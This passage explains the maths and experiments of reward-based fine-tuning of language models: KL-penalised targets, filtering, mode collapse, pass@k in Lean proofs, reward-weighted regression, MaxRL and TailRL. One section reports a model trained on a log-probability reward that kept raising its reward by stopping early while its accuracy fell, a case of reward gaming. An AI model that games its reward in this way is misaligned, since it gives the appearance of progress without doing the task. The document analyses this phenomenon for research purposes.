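For 90% of answers to be correct, β has to be about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the base model is already right 90% of the time, β is infinite, which leaves the model unchanged. Dymetman concludes that developers who use the same β for different base models are mixing up the accuracy they want with the strength of the model they started from. Dymetman proposes choosing the target accuracy μ instead, and estimating the base model's accuracy c by running the verifier on samples from it.

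The same thing happens within a single run, because c differs from problem to problem. The β that raises a 10% success rate to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81. It raises a 50% success rate to 98.8%, but a 1% success rate only to 45%. So at a moderate β, the target itself leaves hard problems mostly unsolved. But GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting, and it multiplies the odds by more than 10^434. At that β, the target is practically the same as the filtered distribution on any problem that the base model has a realistic chance of solving.

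Higher accuracy also requires a larger KL from the base model. If the base model is correct 50% of the time, reaching 90% accuracy requires a KL of 0.37 and reaching 100% requires 0.69, so the last ten percentage points add nearly as much KL as the first forty. The required KL never exceeds log(1/c), where c is the base model's accuracy, so it is finite even for a perfect score.

### Losses that come from the target

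Researchers often measure coverage with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Tilting raises p at every β, so the tilted distribution has a higher pass@k than the base model on every problem and at every k. Pure maximisers also have a higher pass@k because their p is 1, even if they give the same correct answer every time. If a trained model's pass@k falls below the base model's on some problem, the cause is therefore a failure to reach the optimum on that problem, not the objective itself.

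The target can reduce variety among the correct answers, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that even slight differences in reward can easily cause this. The odds between two answers change by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β). With β = 0.001, a difference of 0.1 changes them by a factor of about 10^43. If a developer adds a small bonus for tidy formatting to a pass-or-fail reward, the target puts essentially all its probability on the tidiest correct answers.

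When two answers have equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's odds between them. If one correct solution is 15 times as likely as another under the base model, it is also 15 times as likely under the target, at any β. The filtered distribution keeps all the variety that the base model had among its correct answers, but GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if all the high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, a lopsided base model produces a collapsed target, whatever the strength of the penalty.

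When two answers differ in both reward and base probability, β determines which is more likely in the target. They are equally likely when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their base log-probabilities. In one simulation, the answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and base log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so they should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The policy did switch from one to the other between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

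GX-Chen and colleagues use this relationship to build a different target. They pick an anchor, the high-reward answer with the highest base probability, and change the reward of every answer above a threshold to

anchor's reward + β × log(π0(anchor)/π0(answer))

In our example with β = 0.1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C gets 1.07 and D gets 1.18. These bonuses exactly cancel the base model's preference for B, so each of the three correct answers gets about a third of the probability. The method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, takes two extra lines of code.

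They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. With the ordinary reward, across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With the changed rewards, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still got the format right.

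GX-Chen and colleagues present this as support for their account of the target, but it fits only partly. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's odds between 1 and 2. A run that produces only 1 has therefore gone well past the target, unless the base model almost never output 2, and a run that settles on 2 has gone against it. The fix works, but the collapse it corrects seems to come at least partly from training.

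The gains on more realistic tasks were smaller. On creative questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the changed rewards scored 1.45 on a reward model that it had not trained on, or 1.60 when the penalty used forward KL, compared with 1.32 for the best standard method. It also gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer per question, compared with 3.9 to 4.0. A measure of diversity in meaning didn't improve, and stayed below the untrained model's. On two drug-design tasks, the method found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm.

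Making all correct answers equally likely is also a questionable aim for long texts. A proof with a pointless extra line is a different text from the clean proof, and there are vastly more padded proofs than clean ones. If each were equally likely, most proofs would be padded. The base model's preferences are a nuisance when it has to pick between 1 and 2, but they are the main reason its proofs are readable. In practice, the method only adjusts answers that the model samples, which limits the shift towards padding.

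### When the network can't match the target

A small β can also cause problems when the target distribution is good but the network can't represent it. Minimising the reverse KL to the tilted distribution trades accuracy against everything else, and when β is small, accuracy nearly always takes priority.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and is close to the filtered distribution, at a total variation distance of 0.07. A second is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer, and its distance is 0.54. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its KL divergence is 0.78 higher, so it has the higher objective when β is below about 0.064. The filtered distribution would score higher than both, but if only these two policies are available, a weak penalty favours the one that has lost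 most of the base model's variety.

To test whether training does this, Dymetman ran an experiment small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, where each token is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine. In the base model, each token depends on all the tokens before it, and about 35% of its sequences are correct. The trained policy is a bigram model, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The last token therefore depends only on the middle one and can't be matched directly to the first, so the policy can't reproduce the filtered distribution.

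Dymetman trained the policy from the base model by gradient ascent on the penalised objective, at a range of values of β. Every average was an exact sum over the 27 sequences, so sampling noise played no part. These were the results:

| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
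| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

Accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Entropy fell from about 3.1 near the base model to 0.04, while the filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0. The total variation distance from the filtered distribution ended near 0.67, almost twice the distance of about 0.37 for the closest bigram policy found by direct search. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random base models and got the same pattern. At β = 0.02, the average distance was 0.70, compared with an achievable 0.36.

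However, the policies that cover the target better are much less accurate. The bigram policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered distribution is right only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. For this model class, high accuracy and broad coverage conflict, and the KL-penalised objective with a small β favours accuracy. That might suit a developer who needs one correct answer.

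The limits of the bigram model don't explain the whole collapse either. A bigram policy that is always right can use at most three sequences, because the middle token has to determine the last one and therefore also the first. It can reach three by picking the first token at random and copying it twice, which gives 000, 111 and 222. This policy gets the same reward as one that always outputs 000 but has a lower KL from the base model, so it scores higher at every positive β. The model class therefore explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but the fall from three to one happened because gradient ascent didn't reach the best available policy.

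Dymetman found the same problem even without the restriction. When each token can depend on all the earlier ones, the model class contains the filtered distribution, but exact gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially, so the outcome depended on the path training took.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equation that helps to explain this. They consider a policy with one adjustable score per outcome and follow the gradient of the expected reward, without a penalty. The log-odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

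p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is the current probability of an outcome and a is its reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes have the same reward, they have the same a, but the more probable one gets the larger update. Its lead grows, and so does the size of its next update.

In our example, B, C and D always receive the same reward, but B and C start with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, so B's update is twice as large as C's. If we follow the equation until 99% of the answers are correct, B has 88% of the probability, C has 9% and D has 2%. Filtering would instead give them 60%, 30% and 10%. When accuracy reaches 99.9%, B has about 96%.

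A KL penalty changes the objective, although Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable and say that KL regularisation makes no difference as long as the objective remains expected reward. With any positive β, the tilted distribution is the only optimum, so the penalty must eventually raise the probabilities of C and D again. This effect is weak when β is small, and an answer that has become very rare gets very small updates, so the recovery can take longer than anyone trains for. That fits Dymetman's result with the unrestricted model.

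To fix this, they divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they estimate by counting how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. The policy then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, this makes all correct outcomes equally likely, so it is another way to reach the uniform target rather than the filtered one. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the standard method collapsed onto one region, while the modified method found all four and reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

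### Pass@k and the Lean experiments

The best-known claim about diversity in language models comes from a 2025 paper by Yue and colleagues on whether reinforcement learning gives models reasoning capacity beyond the base model. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions using pass@k. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. In Kruszewski and colleagues' summary, training hadn't discovered the trained models' solutions, because they were already likely under the base model.

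There are two claims here. The first is that training only reweights what the base model could already do, which we should expect when the target is the filtered distribution. The second is that coverage falls below the base model's. As we saw, the target can't produce that result, so training must be failing to reach the target.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested this with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, and trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems, keeping 200 for testing. Each run used 200 steps of 512 attempted proofs, four per problem. They mainly compared their method with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), run without a KL penalty. GRPO is a widely used method that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

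Their own method takes the filtered distribution as its explicit target and changes the measure of distance. The α-divergences are a family that runs from forward KL, as α approaches 0, to reverse KL, as α approaches 1. For a correct answer, the training signal is

(filtered probability/current probability)^(1 − α) − 1

and for a wrong answer it is −1. With a low α, a correct proof that the model produces too rarely gets a much larger signal than one it produces too often. With α close to 1, the ratio hardly matters and all correct proofs count about the same, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. (They cap the signal at 10, because training is unstable at low α without a cap.)

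Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the divergence splits into a penalty for wrong answers and a penalty for having the wrong proportions among the correct ones. As α approaches 1, the penalty for wrong answers grows without limit and outweighs the other. Suppose two of three answers are correct and the target gives each a probability of 50%. One policy gives each correct answer 33%, so it is right 66% of the time. Another gives them 80% and 10%, so it is right 90% of the time. The first policy is closer to the target by forward KL (0.42 compared with 0.57), but the second is closer at α = 0.9 (1.33 compared with 3.47).

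On the 200 test problems, the models scored as follows:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO solved far more problems on the first attempt, but the base model overtook it by 16 attempts. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 173 of the 200 problems and GRPO solved 162. The runs with different values of α had the same target, yet their pass@256 ranged from 81.5% to 88.5%, so the difference comes from how training approached the target. This is good evidence for Kruszewski and colleagues' conclusion that the filtered distribution isn't what destroys coverage. The α = 0.25 model solved only four more problems than the base model, too few to conclude that its coverage is better.

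α = 0.96 is arguably the most useful setting. It has almost the same pass@1 as GRPO, and its pass@256 is one problem short of the base model's. That suggests the trade-off is less severe than the extremes imply.

The filtered distribution would do much better than any of these models. It is always right on a problem that the base model can solve at all, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. Some of the shortfall arises because the models don't fully generalise to the test problems, which were not in training. The model also attempted each training problem only about ten times over the whole run. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, ten attempts have only about a 10% chance of including a correct proof.

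Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the test problems by how often each model solved them. GRPO turned many medium and hard problems into easy ones, but others that the base model had sometimes solved became unsolvable within 256 attempts. Pass@k on a single problem depends only on the success rate, so this polarisation makes the average curves cross. With α = 0.25 the improvements were smaller, but only three problems became unsolvable. On one problem they examined closely, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs. Repeating a proof doesn't lower pass@k on that problem if the proof is correct, but if it is wrong, the repeated attempts add no chance of success.

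They can't yet separate two explanations for the effect of α. A network that can't match the filtered distribution may have a different best approximation under each divergence, or the divergences may lead training along different paths to similar optima. To test this, they propose raising α gradually during training. If a model trained that way keeps more coverage than one trained at high α from the start, the training path matters. Dymetman's bigram and unrestricted experiments suggest that both explanations can be right.

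The base model can also make some problems impossible to learn. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) models reasoning as a series of choices among simple tasks, with a reward only for the final answer. If the base model is poor, a correct intermediate step may lead to a correct final answer too rarely for training to reinforce it. The paper proves that RLVR can then fail to learn even very simple combinations of tasks. The filtered distribution would still be perfect on those problems, since a small chance of success is enough to define it. But training has to estimate from samples which steps help, and in these cases the estimates favour the wrong steps.

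The paper also points out that a model can earn full reward while consistently using wrong intermediate steps. This problem is in the target distribution itself, which is conditioned only on the verifier accepting the answer. If the verifier checks only the final number, the target includes lucky guesses and solutions whose mistakes cancel out, in the same relative proportions as the base model. Lean avoids this by checking the whole proof.

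### Filtering and sharpening

Sceptics in the pass@k debate often say that reinforcement learning merely "sharpens" the base model. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, define this word precisely and test the claim. Sharpening a model makes its likely outputs more likely, for example by squaring every probability and rescaling, without using any information about which outputs are correct.

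Unlike filtering, sharpening can make a wrong answer more likely. Squaring the probabilities in the four-answer example raises A, which is wrong, from 50% to 68%. Sharpening helps only when the base model's most likely outputs tend to be right, while filtering works even if the correct answer starts out rare.

Mittal and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning code for both and changed only the reward. In one condition the reward was 1 for a correct final answer. In the other it was the log-probability of the output under the base model. Their largest model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, trained for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems, and they tested it on competition problems. These are the results on AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems:

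| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.5% | 45.6% |
| Correctness reward | 40.9% | 66.7% |
| Sharpening, final checkpoint | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Sharpening, best checkpoint | 35.4% | 60.0% |

Sharpening improved the model at first and then made it much worse, although the reward kept rising. The model got worse because it learned to stop early. Every extra token lowers a text's log-probability, so the most probable texts are short. When Mittal and colleagues instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write texts of a fixed length, its final score on an easier test was 60.0% rather than 19.6%. The sharpened target was therefore bad, and the model got worse as it approached it. In the Lean experiments, by contrast, the target was good but training failed to reach it.

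The correctness reward gave stable improvements, so it does more than sharpen the base model in this sense. It may still only *filter* the base model, because filtering also uses the correctness signal. The experiment doesn't test whether going "beyond sharpening" also means going beyond what the base model could do.

The rise in pass@16 is evidence against a general claim that RLVR narrows coverage, but it is limited evidence, because 16 attempts is few compared with the 256 in the Lean experiments, where the curves crossed at about 16. The gain also depended on how hard the test problems were. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier problems, the correctness reward raised pass@1 from 58.3% to 66.9%, but pass@16 only from 87.5% to 87.9%.

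Mittal and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model with the correctness reward and an ordinary KL penalty. With β = 0.01 it reached 36.9% on pass@1 and 56.7% on pass@16. With β = 0.0001 it reached 45.3% and 71.1%, the highest pass@16 of any final checkpoint on that test and slightly above the run with no penalty. Both values of β are small enough that the target is close to the filtered distribution on any problem the base model solves at least 1% of the time. The 14-point gap in pass@16 therefore reflects differences in how far each run had progressed after 1,000 steps and how well its training carried over to new problems.

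## Reward-weighted regression and repeated conditioning

Developers who train a model on its own successful answers usually do so for more than one round. In each round, they sample from the latest model, select or weight the answers, and train on them. One round is conditioning, but many rounds can produce a pure reward maximiser, depending on the weights.

### Refitting a policy to weighted samples

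In reward-weighted regression, we repeatedly sample actions from the current policy and refit the policy to them by maximum likelihood, weighting each action by its reward. Suppose 100 samples from the base model in the four-answer example contain 50 A's, 30 B's, 15 C's and 5 D's. The A's have a reward of 0 and drop out, each B and C counts once, and each D counts twice. The refitted policy gives B, C and D probabilities of 30/55, 15/55 and 10/55, or about 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

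With unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution, the update is

new probability = old probability × reward / average reward under the old policy

This is Bayes' rule with the reward as the likelihood. Halving the rewards puts them between 0 and 1 without affecting the update, so we can read each one as the chance that a coin comes up "yes". That chance is now linear in the reward instead of exponential.

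The gain from one round is the variance of the reward divided by its average. In the example, this is 0.3475/0.55, or 0.63, so the expected reward rises from 0.55 to 1.18. Russo proves that with pass-or-fail outcomes and a single decision, the gain divided by the old success rate equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one, another measure of distance that heavily penalises raising the probability of rare actions. A developer can therefore tell how much a round of conditioning has helped by measuring how far the policy moved, without collecting new samples.

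### The derivation by expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. It alternates between inferring the hidden part from the current model and refitting the model to what was inferred. *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997) uses EM to explain Hinton's 1989 relative payoff procedure, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that isn't based on following a gradient. The paper shows that, under some conditions, the procedure is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a lot.

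In this use of EM, we observe a success, and the action that produced it is hidden. Write J(π) for the average reward, the sum of π(a) r(a) over all actions a. For any distribution q over the actions that earn some reward, Jensen's inequality gives

log J(π) ≥ Σ q(a) log( π(a) r(a) / q(a) )

- In the E-step, we hold π at the current policy π_n and choose q to make the two sides equal. The answer is q(a) = π_n(a) r(a) / J(π_n), the posterior over the hidden action.
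- In the M-step, we hold q fixed and choose π to maximise the right-hand side. Only the term Σ q(a) log π(a) depends on π, so this is the weighted maximum-likelihood fit.

After the E-step, the bound equals log J(π_n). The M-step raises the bound, and log J(π) can't be below it, so the average reward can't fall. The argument holds even when the network can't match q exactly, as long as the refit increases the weighted likelihood. It requires exact averages, so a round based on a small sample can make the policy worse.

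We used the same inequality to derive the evidence lower bound for KL-penalised fine-tuning. In that derivation, the base model stayed fixed as the prior while the policy approached the posterior. In EM, each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior, so the policy can keep changing.

### Robot arms

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, applied the method to robot arms. Their controller had to turn a desired hand movement into joint commands. An arm with spare joints can make the same movement in infinitely many ways, so they penalised each command in proportion to its squared distance from a default command.

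Weights have to be positive and larger for better actions, so Peters and Schaal converted costs into weights proportional to exp(−τ × cost), where τ corresponds to 1/β. They also re-estimated τ each round as one divided by the weighted average cost. As the commands improve and the cost falls, τ rises and the weighting gets sharper. On a problem with a one-dimensional state and action, adapting τ made learning about four times as fast.

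The policy was a normal distribution around a linear function of the arm's state, so each refit was a weighted least-squares regression. This has the same problem as Levine's single-peaked distribution, which averaged two good actions into a bad one. Peters and Schaal avoided it by fitting a separate linear controller for each small region of arm positions and speeds. Within such a region, if several commands produce the same hand acceleration, their average does too.

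After about two hours of real-time training, a simulated arm with three joints could trace a figure of eight with commands almost identical to the optimal ones, which were calculated analytically. A simulated arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed its path almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum. The experiments compared the method only with the analytic solution, so they show that it can handle continuous, high-dimensional actions, but not that it beats other learning methods.

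### What k rounds add up to

Suppose each answer has a fixed weight w. Every exact round multiplies its probability by w and rescales, so after k rounds

π_k(answer) = π0(answer) × w^k / (a normalising constant)

If w = exp(r/β), then w^k = exp(kr/β) = exp(r/(β/k)), so k rounds at penalty strength β produce exactly the KL-penalised optimum at strength β/k. After one round, the policy still balances reward against staying close to the base model. As the number of rounds grows without limit, it approaches the pure reward maximiser.

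This is the probability of D in the four-answer example after different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds | Weights exp(r), so β = 1 | Weights equal to the reward | Filter, reward at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Weighting by the raw reward r fits the same formula, because r = exp(log r). After k rounds, the result is the KL-penalised optimum for the logarithm of the reward, with penalty strength 1/k. A has reward 0, so its log reward is minus infinity and its probability drops to 0 in the first round.

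Adding a constant to every reward affects raw weighting but not exponential weighting. With the original rewards, D reaches 99% in ten rounds. Adding 5 to each reward lowers the ratio of D's reward to B's from 2 to 7/6, and D then takes 45 rounds to reach 99%. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, warn of this slowdown when developers shift rewards to make them positive, and credit Dayan and Hinton with observing it earlier.

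The β/k rule also applies when a developer runs RLHF several times in a row, each time measuring the KL penalty from the latest model. If every run reaches its optimum, four runs at β = 1 end at the same distribution as one run at β = 0.25. The penalty keeps each run close to its own starting model, but nothing keeps the final model close to the original base model.

### When a second round changes nothing

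With a pass-or-fail reward, filtering gives each answer a weight of 0 or 1. Conditioning k times raises these weights to the power k, which leaves them unchanged, so exact conditioning reaches the filtered distribution in one round and stays there. As we saw, that distribution is already a pure maximiser.

This holds only if the answer determines whether it passes. In Russo's slot machine example, the arms pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505, so a second success is new evidence. Each round multiplies the odds of the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. After k rounds, the policy is the starting policy conditioned on the chosen arm paying out k times in a row. Starting from even odds, it takes 230 rounds to give the better arm 99% of the probability.

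Finite samples also distort the result, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose each refit copies the frequencies in a batch of N accepted answers. B's share should stay at 60%, but if one batch happens to contain 65% B's, the next round starts from 65% and has no tendency to return to 60%. Geneticists call this drift. The chance that two sampled answers differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round. With N = 20, it falls from 0.54 to about 0.19 after 20 rounds. After enough rounds, only one answer remains, and it will be B with probability 0.6, C with probability 0.3 and D with probability 0.1. Larger batches slow the drift, and sampling from the original base model in every round prevents it from accumulating. Repeated filtering can cause mode collapse even though the target has all of the base model's variety and never changes.

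### Convergence

In tasks with several steps, the weights don't stay fixed. The weight for an action is its expected future reward if the current policy makes all the later choices, which is usually written Q. As the policy improves, Q changes, so k rounds multiply k different weights and the β/k rule no longer applies directly. Repeating the update still leads to an optimal policy, as Štrupl and colleagues proved under these assumptions:

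- Rewards are positive and bounded, and depend only on the state and the action. A developer who knows a lower bound can shift the rewards to make them positive.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability.
- Future rewards count for less the later they arrive.
- Each update uses exact values of Q, and the policy can represent any distribution.

(If states or actions are continuous, some smoothness and boundedness conditions also apply.) The expected reward then never falls between rounds and converges to the optimum. With finitely many states and actions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but with continuous ones it can shrink more slowly. Štrupl and colleagues illustrated the theorem on a small grid of four rooms, where the policy converged smoothly from 100 random starting points.

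Neural networks and finite samples violate the last assumption. Štrupl and colleagues expect an approximate policy to reach a local optimum at best.

The theorem leaves open how many rounds pass before the error starts to shrink at the constant rate. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give explicit counts for the same update, and also allow some rewards to be zero. They prove convergence to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy could already take. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, let s be the starting probability of the best action and ρ the ratio of the best reward to the second best. The expected reward is within ε of the maximum after at most

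log( (1 − s) / (s × ε) ) / log ρ

rounds, rounded up. If we halve the rewards in the four-answer example, s is 0.05 and ρ is 2, so for ε = 0.01 the formula guarantees success after 11 rounds. The exact calculation gives 9. If D's base probability were one in a million, 27 rounds would be enough. That is surprisingly few, because each round doubles D's odds against B and C. But this holds only for exact updates, and a developer who draws a thousand samples per round will probably never see a D to reinforce.

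When rewards vary at random, exponential weighting can make the process converge to the wrong action. Peters and Schaal required that transforming the reward leave the optimal solution unchanged, and assumed that an increasing function with a fixed integral was enough to ensure this. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions. One always earns a reward of 1, while the other earns 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so it is worse, with an average of 2/3. If we weight samples by 3 to the power of the reward, the first action has a weight of 3 and the second has an average weight of 11/3, so every round shifts probability towards the worse action. With weights of exp(r/β), this happens whenever β is below about 1.44. Štrupl and colleagues therefore restrict their proof to linear transformations of the reward. The β/k rule has the same limitation because it requires each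 answer to have a fixed reward.

### The gradient of log success

EM maximises the log of the expected reward, while standard reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward. For one prompt, both have the same optimum because the logarithm is an increasing function. But a model trains on many prompts, and the two objectives can then have different optima because the average of the logs isn't the log of the average.

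Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to design a training method, MaxRL, for pass-or-fail rewards. Let p be the model's chance of answering a prompt correctly. The score of a sampled answer is the gradient of its log-probability, meaning the direction in which to change the network's weights to make that answer more likely. The gradient of p is the average, over all samples, of the score times the reward. Dividing by p turns this into an average over successful samples only:

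gradient of log p = (gradient of p) / p = average score of the successful samples

A small gradient ascent step on log p is therefore a small step of supervised training on the model's own correct answers. It is also the first gradient step of the M-step in reward-weighted regression with rewards of 0 and 1.

However, stopping after one step changes the result. In the four-answer example, completing the refit would preserve the relative odds of B, C and D, but following the gradient makes B gain on C and D, as in Sinha and colleagues' equation. On a single prompt, following the gradient of log p takes the policy along the same path as following the gradient of p, only at a different speed, so MaxRL doesn't remove this cause of collapse among correct answers.

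Taking the logarithm of each prompt's success rate changes the trade-off between prompts. Suppose a network could have success rates of 90% and 1% on two prompts, or 80% and 10%. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, which is higher for the first pair (45.5% compared with 45%). MaxRL maximises the sum of the logarithms, which is higher for the second pair (−2.53 compared with −4.71). If the network could reach 100% on both prompts, that would maximise both objectives.

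In general, we can describe each method by how much weight it puts on a small increase in a prompt's success rate:

| Method | Formula | p = 1% | p = 50% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, order 16 | (1 − (1 − p)^16)/p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Log success | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.0 |

GRPO gives a prompt that the model nearly always solves as much weight as one it nearly always fails. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this contributes to GRPO's loss of pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems.

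### Pass@k and the number of samples

The logarithm also has an expansion in terms of pass@k:

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

Each (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

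MaxRL draws N samples for a prompt and averages the scores of the correct ones. If all N fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N, the prompt contributes nothing. The expected update is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N times the gradient of log p, and this equals the first N terms of the expansion exactly. With N = 1 this is standard reinforcement learning, and as N grows it approaches the full logarithm. In most methods, more samples make the estimate of a fixed objective less noisy, but in MaxRL they also change the objective. (The version that Tajwar and colleagues train also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which makes its order N − 1.)

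Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet image classification, where the exact gradient of log p is available. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched ordinary supervised training, while standard reinforcement learning barely improved from its low starting accuracy. They then trained a model with about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes. MaxRL with only 4 samples per maze beat RLOO, a common method for maximising expected reward, with 128 samples, and MaxRL with 16 samples beat GRPO with 128. Both results held for every pass@k they measured, including pass@1.

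A 360-million-parameter model trained on a fixed set of school-level mathematics problems improved more slowly at first with MaxRL than with RLOO or GRPO. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at 50. Its pass@k was also above the base model's for much of the run, while pass@k with RLOO and GRPO fell far below the base model's.

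Tajwar and colleagues ran their largest test on Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 problems with 16 samples per problem. They evaluated both models on four mathematics benchmarks. In seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO, with similar or better pass@1. With a perfect verifier to select correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

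These results suggest that much of the lost coverage in ordinary training comes from how the objective weights different prompts. They also fit the Lean experiments, in which GRPO made some problems easy and others unsolvable. Tajwar and colleagues found that RLOO and GRPO pushed success rates towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out. But MaxRL provides no learning signal on a prompt where every sample fails, so it still can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

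The full logarithm need not be the best choice either. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) studies a family of objectives with weights p^(−γ), where γ = 0 is standard reinforcement learning, γ = 1 is the log objective, and larger values favour hard prompts even more. It compares how much equal-sized updates immediately improve the evaluation metric, treating each prompt as if it had its own parameters. By that measure, γ = 0 is always best if the metric is pass@1, because following the metric's own gradient improves it fastest. Noise is another argument against a high γ, since at γ = 1 a prompt with one success in 32 samples gets a full-strength update from a single answer.

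Zheng's analysis covers a single step and uses a stylised example, not training runs. In the maze experiments, MaxRL eventually outperformed RLOO even on pass@1, so the objective that gives the best next step isn't necessarily the best over thousands of steps. If a prompt gets too little weight early on, the model may stop producing any successes on it to learn from.

### Graded rewards

MaxRL needs a reward of 0 or 1. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to graded rewards by treating every reward threshold as a pass-or-fail test. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is the chance of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, instead maximises the average of the logarithm of that chance.

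In the four-answer example with halved rewards, B, C and D pass at thresholds below 0.5, so the base model passes with probability 0.50. Only D passes at thresholds from 0.5 up to 1, where the probability is 0.05. At each threshold, the gradient of the log-probability of passing is the average score of the samples that pass. TailRL averages these gradients, so its update trains the model to imitate an equal mixture of two filtered distributions, one conditioned on B, C or D and the other on D alone. The mixture gives B 0.30, C 0.15 and D 0.55. Each sampled D therefore counts 11 times as much as a sampled B, compared with twice as much in reward-weighted regression.

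Unlike MaxRL, TailRL changes the direction of training even on a single prompt. The best unrestricted policy still answers D every time, because D passes every threshold, but a rare D has a much stronger influence early in training. With pass-or-fail rewards, all the thresholds are equivalent and TailRL reduces to MaxRL. TailRL's gradient has an expansion that matches MaxRL's, with the expected highest reward among k samples in place of pass@k.

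With a finite batch, each threshold has one unit of credit, which the samples above it share equally. If only one sample is above the highest thresholds, it gets all of their credit. On mazes that the starting policy solved only 0.01% of the time, TailRL learned but the methods based on expected reward failed. On a task of locating items on a computer screen, TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 128 to 256 times fewer samples.

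The average reward can miss rare, large improvements, and this is clearest in the task of making programs run faster. GRPO and RLOO collapsed to copying the input program, which is safe but gives no speedup. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original. The rare large speedups were in the policy's distribution from the start or appeared during training, and TailRL gave them enough weight to keep them there.

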